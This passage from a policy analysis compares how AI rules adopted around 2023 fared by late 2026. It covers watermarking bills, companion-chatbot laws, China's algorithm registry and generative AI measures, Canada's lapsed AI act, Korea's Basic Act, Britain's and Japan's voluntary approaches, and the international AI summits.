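In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) studied how well such laws match the technology. They searched legislative trackers and official websites for terms such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes", covering January 2022 to 3 January 2025. They found 43 relevant bills and laws and six other relevant policy documents. Thirty-two of the 43 came from US states, ten from Congress and one, the AI Act, from the EU. Two researchers sorted the provisions by who had to act, what content they covered and what happened after a violation.

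Only seven of the 43 proposals became law: two in California, one each in Colorado, Florida, Utah and Wisconsin, and the AI Act. Most of the others lapsed when a legislative session ended. Twenty-six of the 43 put the duty on people who use AI, often in election advertising, while 14 put it on the companies that provide the models.

The gap between law and technology is widest for hidden watermarks, which people cannot see but software can detect. In a common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model favours one group. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured group, and the probability of finding 140 or more by chance is below one in 100 million. In a ten-word answer, seven favoured words are almost no evidence of a watermark, because seven or more would turn up by chance about 17% of the time.

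A model therefore cannot reliably mark every answer, and it has no choice of words when a question has only one correct answer. Yet Fábrega and colleagues found that every bill aimed at providers set broad requirements for outputs that could be impossible to meet if read literally. Only two of the 14 bills that required some form of hidden mark mentioned how anyone would detect it. A company could in theory comply with the other 12 by adding a mark that nobody could detect.

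Marks are also easy to lose. Paraphrasing can remove one from text, and compression can damage one in an image. Seven bills banned removing disclosures, which could make ordinary editing, or research into better watermarks, illegal. Article 50 requires marks to be as durable as is technically feasible. This avoids demanding the impossible, but what companies must do changes as the technology improves. A watermark might also survive cropping but not compression, and the law does not specify which matters more.

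Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed hidden watermarks by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI built one for text but did not release it. In a survey, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its answers. This helps explain why a promise to watermark might not be enough, since the first company to mark its text could lose customers to those that did not.

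### Two histories, five tests

The chatbot laws draw mostly on one another and on earlier laws on social media and privacy. According to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Washington defines a companion much as California does, and New York's second law also uses their shared phrase "natural language interface". Newsom's office placed SB 243 alongside earlier protections against social media addiction (Governor of California, 2025). Governor Hochul similarly presented New York's 2026 law as building on the state's rules for addictive feeds.

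The one direct textual link to 2023 is in New York's second law, which defines "AI model" and "generative artificial intelligence" in nearly the same words as that year's executive order 14110, including the phrase "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data". Legislators used the revoked order's vocabulary for a problem it barely addressed. The disclosure rules have a more substantial link, because the duty to mark AI-generated content entered the AI Act in 2023.

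Both groups of laws had alternatives. California's legislature passed AB 1064 before Newsom vetoed it, and most of the watermarking bills put the burden on users rather than providers. Disclosure policies have also lasted better after their first backers left. The guidance on synthetic content that NIST wrote under Biden's order remained in place after the order was revoked. The chatbot laws are too recent to have been tested much, but California replaced SB 243's rules for minors within 11 months of signing them, while keeping the definition and the crisis protocol. New York expressly left its first law in force when it passed the second. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that the new bill was "layered on top" of a framework less than six months old.

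A software company can easily change a reminder from every three hours to every hour. Replacing a marking standard could be much harder, because a mark is useful only if other companies' software can read it. C2PA, an industry coalition launched in 2021, promotes a shared format for recording where content came from, and its members include camera makers, news organisations and AI developers. If their products come to depend on this format, switching to a better one may be difficult, as it was with railway gauges. This lock-in would come more from an industry standard that predates ChatGPT than from the laws of 2023.

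A state starting from scratch today would very probably regulate companion chatbots, given the deaths and lawsuits. Most states that have regulated them had no general AI law from 2023 to build on. Disclosure rules would also be an obvious choice because they are easy to explain and demand less of companies than most alternatives.

### Did the early priorities delay these laws?

Attention to other dangers plausibly slowed action on emotional reliance. Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, argues that talk of a future general intelligence became an excuse for not regulating existing products. Participants at the Bletchley summit discussed catastrophic harm in the same month that Juliana Peralta died. The AI Act requires providers of ordinary general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, but not to test how their models affect lonely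 or suicidal users. Legislative time is also limited, and California spent much of its 2024 AI debate on SB 1047.

But few legislators could have known about the harm in 2023. Peralta's family sued almost two years after her death, and New York and California both legislated in 2025, as the lawsuits accumulated. Work on catastrophic risk did not prevent work on chatbots, either. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 about two weeks apart, and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored both New York's RAISE Act and its second chatbot law. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems and those that exploit children's vulnerability, but that ban may be hard to apply to a chatbot that flatters everyone because of how its developer trained it.

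The argument about copyright is weaker still. Publishers and artists had organisations and existing legal rights to press their claims. The families of chatbot users had no trade body and, at first, no public example to point to, and removing copyright from the AI Act would not have given them either.

Italy's privacy regulator issued an order against Replika as early as February 2023 because it could use existing law. Most American states had no comparable regulator, so officials who saw the danger would have needed a new statute before they could act.

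## Countries compared: where the measures of 2023 lasted and where they did not

When ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, already kept a registry of algorithms and had written two sets of rules on them. Canada had an AI bill before Parliament, Britain planned to leave AI to its existing regulators, South Korean legislators were working on several bills, and Japan relied on guidelines. All five governments faced the same new technology at the same time, so comparing them may show how much their existing institutions shaped what followed.

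### A Chinese registry older than ChatGPT

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, follows China's first algorithm rules back to the news app Toutiao. Its software chose stories for each reader, which threatened the Communist Party's control over which news people saw. The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They required companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and gave users the right to turn recommendations off. They also protected workers scheduled by algorithms, because a 2020 magazine article had caused an outcry over the dangers to food delivery riders.

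The same rules created the algorithm registry. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or move large numbers of people to act ("social mobilization capabilities") had to describe the algorithm to the regulator and assess its security. From January 2023, the rules on "deep synthesis", a term regulators used after technology companies persuaded them to avoid the more ominous "deepfakes", applied the same duty to AI-generated content.

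Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers many of these early provisions too vague to enforce. But officials learned from running the registry which information was useful and what companies could technically do. Learning through use is one of Arthur's four conditions for increasing returns, and it gave the CAC a good reason to reuse the registry for chatbots.

### A strict draft and a milder regulation

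The CAC published its first draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), would have required providers to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Nobody who trains a model on a large part of the web can guarantee that. The final text, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), only requires providers to take "effective measures" to improve the data.

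Several requirements that the CAC dropped or narrowed in 2023 returned in April 2026 in rules on chatbots that behave like people. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises those rules article by article.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, in force August 2023 | Rules on human-like services, in force July 2026 |
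|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | None stated | Research and internal use | Customer service, work assistants, education and similar tools |
| Illegal output | Filter it and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining | Prevent it, including content that encourages self-harm |
| Over-reliance | Prevent it in all users | Prevent it in minors | Do not induce it in any user |
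| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that can sway opinion or mobilise people | Before launch, and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

The consultation closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved a revised text internally on 23 May. Guarini Global links many of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes close to the government. Carnegie Endowment also points to economic pressures. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% that June, American export controls threatened the supply of AI chips, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed the final text directly after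 the CAC, and the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence in Chinese government.

Guarini Global presents security assessments and filing as offsetting the lighter penalties. But the April draft had required every public service to do both, so the final text narrowed these duties too. The CAC gave up much of what it had proposed in 2023 but kept the assessment and filing procedure, which it already knew how to run.

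### What filing involves

A service that could influence public opinion must pass a safety assessment before the regulator accepts its filing. The Interim Measures do not describe the assessment, so TC260, a standards committee linked to the CAC, did so in a technical document of February 2024. The document, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, specifies what providers must assess and requires them to submit a report. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes an earlier draft, which listed 31 main risks and barred developers from training on any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or inappropriate.

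The Chinese government turned this document into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard adds detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models often.

Guarini Global reports that eleven companies had completed filings by early September 2023, less than a month after the Interim Measures took effect. The later totals come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

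| Date | Services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

New filings rose from an average of about 20 a month in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. These figures leave out applications that officials refused or companies abandoned, so they show that the system is busy but not how strict it is.

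Other parts of the market now depend on the registry. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model registers the app with local officials, who had registered 955 apps and functions by the end of October. Each must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number. Under the 2026 rules, app stores must also check the assessment and filing status of human-like services before listing them. The registry is embedded in Bell's sense, because abolishing it would disrupt the app developers and stores that use its numbers as well as the CAC.

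Officials built on the labelling duty in the deep synthesis rules in much the same way. New measures in force since September 2025 require both a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata.

### Rules for chatbots that behave like people

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on human-like services in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The draft repeats a promise from the Interim Measures that supervision will be tolerant, cautious and graded by risk. It covered any service that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users, but the final text, translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers only *continuous* emotional interaction. As in 2023, the CAC narrowed its draft after consultation, and the planning commission was the second signatory.

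China's rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. American states came up with similar ideas at about the same time, but China also requires special guidance for elderly users and prohibits content that violates "socialist core values".

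In 2023 China dropped the duty to prevent over-reliance by adults, then revived it in 2026. The April 2023 draft shows that at least one government had thought about dependence on chatbots before the lawsuits in the United States. This concern probably came more from China's long campaign against internet and gaming addiction than from evidence about chatbots.

The 2026 range of fines is identical to the one in the 2023 draft, but the match is weak evidence of another revival, because both ranges probably come from a State Council notice of 2021. That notice caps the fines that ministries can create in their own rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a violation harms life or health.

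段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe these rules as part of a burst of activity in early 2026 that also included ethics reviews, standards for humanoid robots and a draft on digital humans. None of this replaced the earlier rules, so a company that offers a virtual friend must now comply with those on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI as well as the new ones.

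### How far China's path was already set

China's generative AI regime grew mostly from its algorithm rules of 2021 and 2022. The Interim Measures cite those rules by name for filing and labelling, which is better evidence of the connection than shared wording. China also had a real alternative in a general AI law. Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2023 included a draft of one. The government postponed it and kept adding narrower rules. In July 2026 the planning commission called for faster work on the law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), so the narrower rules have delayed it without making it unnecessary.

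The same party and regulator remain in charge in China, so the regulatory regime has not been tested by losing its backers. The Party also wanted to control online content long before it had an algorithm registry, and would want to control chatbots today even if it had never regulated Toutiao. Path dependence therefore explains its choice of regulatory tools better than its aim of controlling content. A government starting from scratch might have licensed developers or written one general law, but it would almost certainly have policed what chatbots say about politics.

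### Two parliaments in crisis

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, was part of a larger privacy bill. It left many important details to later regulations, including which systems counted as "high-impact". The industry minister proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems, but a House of Commons committee spent so long on the privacy sections that it never finished reviewing the AI part.

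On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, which killed every unfinished government bill, including the one containing the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, put more emphasis on economic growth and declined to bring the act back in its old form. The federal government's voluntary code for generative AI, published in September 2023, was unaffected because it had not needed a vote in Parliament.

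South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, during a worse political crisis than Canada's. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks earlier, and the assembly had impeached him on 14 December. Political crisis alone therefore does not explain the loss of Canada's bill. The Korean parties had already agreed on their text in committee, while Canadian members were still arguing about theirs.

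The Korean act merged 19 bills and took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for the AI industry with duties on "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or lending, and requires companies to label generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The mild penalties and the money for industry probably made the act easier to pass, but they give companies less reason to fear it.

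### Britain and Japan avoid binding rules

Britain's government decided in March 2023 to give its existing regulators five principles for AI instead of proposing a new law. That year it also set up a £100 million taskforce to study advanced models, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill to create them.

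In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Much of the institute's technical work continued, because its researchers had been testing models for dangerous abilities from the start. In June 2025 the American institute went through a similar change.

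On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the announcement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, described a proposed "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, which Britain will promote as president of the G20 in 2027. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

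The institute may have made it easier for British governments to do without a statute, because ministers could point to real testing when asked what they were doing about AI. But ministers also wanted investment and good relations with Washington, and either aim would have discouraged a bill even without the institute. The September recommendation suggests that the institute has not ended the demand for a law.

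Japan kept its preference for voluntary measures and gave it a legal basis. Its government had led the G7 talks that produced the Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023. In May 2025 its parliament passed an AI promotion act, which created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan. The act, which took full effect in September 2025, lets the government investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and advise the companies involved, but it contains no fines. Companies that already followed the voluntary guidelines had little to change, so Japan's approach persisted with hardly any lock-in.

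### From Bletchley to Delhi

The international meetings kept going after 2023, while their purpose changed with each host.

| Summit | Main emphasis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | A declaration by 28 governments and the EU, and a scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Companies' promises to publish safety frameworks, and a plan for institutes to cooperate |
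| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, public benefit and sustainability | A statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Economic development and access to AI | A voluntary declaration that more than 80 countries supported, including the United States and China |

More countries joined as the demands became less specific. At Bletchley, a fairly small group discussed particular dangers. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In Delhi, governments that disagreed about regulation could still support wider access to computers and training. The summits are a good example of conversion, since later hosts used a format created for safety to pursue other aims.

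The scientific report changed less. Ninety-six experts from 30 countries prepared the 2025 edition (Mark and Morison, 2025, *Governing AI Decision‐Making*), and another edition appeared before the Delhi summit. The report had its own chair, writers and timetable, so it did not depend on each host's choice of theme.

The network of institutes began with a statement of intent in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed. In December 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The change probably helped to keep the Americans involved, because their government wants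 better tests but dislikes the politics of AI safety.

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the ten. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a pivotal moment for the country's handling of frontier AI. In July 2026 Shanghai hosted the signing of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Governments can belong to both bodies, but the broad group that met at Bletchley no longer has a single place to work on testing.

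### Have governments softened?

Mark and Morison argue in *Politics and Governance* that the United States, the EU and China have all softened their approach since 2024. They studied policy papers, proposed regulations and official statements from 2020 to early 2025 that were prominent or had influenced regulation. They used the political scientist Carol Bacchi's method of inferring what a government thinks is wrong from the solutions it proposes. On this reading, American officials worry about falling behind in innovation, Europeans about a lack of public trust, and Chinese officials about instability. Mark and Morison conclude that all three came to put innovation ahead of accountability despite these different concerns.

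Mark and Morison's American evidence includes the revocation of executive order 14110 and new guidance on how federal agencies use AI. In Europe, the Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, days after announcing a €200 billion investment plan. The evidence from China is much weaker. Their best example is the milder text of the Interim Measures, which dates from July 2023 and so cannot show a change after 2024. The labelling rules of 2025, which they also discuss, added duties. Mark and Morison did not score documents for strictness, so another researcher could choose different texts and find a different trend.

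The events of 2026 support part of the argument. Mark and Morison write mainly about algorithmic decision-making in government, such as software that helps officials decide welfare claims or helps judges decide sentences. Rules on automated decisions have been relaxed or delayed. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which cover many such uses, and Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one.

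Rules for frontier models and companion chatbots have tightened instead. Illinois required outside audits, the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers, and the US government forced a model off the market. In China, the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps in the registry, although the two counts may cover different kinds of product. The description of a "general" softening fits early 2025 fairly well but not 2026.

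The Carnegie Endowment offers a better explanation for China. It argues that the Party tightens control when the economy is strong and the Party is confident in Chinese technology, and loosens it when the economy and that confidence are weak. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek's success in early 2025, confidence was high but the economy was still weak, so the theory didn't clearly predict what the Party would do. The stricter rules of 2026 suggest that confidence in the technology mattered more than the weak economy, at least for chatbots.

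### What seven cases can show

| Country or bloc | Measure of 2023 | Fate by December 2026 | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures and the filing of services | Kept, with new layers | An experienced regulator, a working registry and the Party's interest in controlling content |
| Canada | Amendments to the AI and Data Act | Dropped | The session ended before the committee had finished, and the next government had other priorities |
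| Britain | Safety institute without a statute | Reworked, with a new name and a narrower purpose | Useful expertise and little opposition from companies |
| South Korea | Competing AI bills | Reworked into one law | Agreement between parties on mild duties and support for industry |
| Japan | Guidelines and the Hiroshima code | Kept, with a promotion act added | A long-standing preference for voluntary rules |
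| EU | Political agreement on the AI Act | Duties on models kept, high-risk rules delayed | The office and the code for models were already in place |
| United States | Executive order 14110 | Revoked, with parts revived in state laws | The order depended on the president alone |

A comparison of so few countries is most useful for ruling out simple explanations. Coming first was not enough to make a measure last, since Canada's bill did worse than China's Interim Measures, which came a year later. Nor did only binding rules last, as the British institute and Japan's guidelines both survived. The measures that survived mostly had an office, a budget or a procedure that could keep working without another vote.

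This pattern is suggestive, but seven cases are too few to separate the possible causes. Suppose that a measure's survival depends on four conditions: an experienced regulator, a secure majority in parliament, a leading AI developer at home, and a draft law that predates ChatGPT. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and seven governments can cover at most seven of them. China and Canada, for example, differ on nearly everything, so comparing them alone cannot show which difference mattered.

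Some researchers study combinations like these with fuzzy-set analysis. They score each country between 0 and 1 on every condition, then look for combinations that regularly occur with the same outcome. Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025), in *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*, describe a study of this kind by Sun and Chen, which found that rich countries with strong research tend to decentralise AI governance, while countries with weak capacity and high perceived ethical risks tend to centralise it. The method can handle several causes at once, but it cannot show what would happen under combinations that no country has.

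Governments also watch one another. Sheehan found that Chinese policymakers and scholars studied a deepfake video by the American outlet BuzzFeed News and New York City's debates on algorithmic transparency. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in the same week. If one government copies another, their agreement is closer to one observation than two, and including more countries that copied the same model adds little evidence.

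Tracing decisions within a country gives firmer evidence than comparing countries. The Chinese drafts show which demands the CAC abandoned in 2023, and the final text names the older rules that supplied the filing procedure. The Canadian committee's record shows where the bill stopped. Neither record shows what China would have done without its registry, or whether Canada's bill would have survived if Parliament had sat for another six months.
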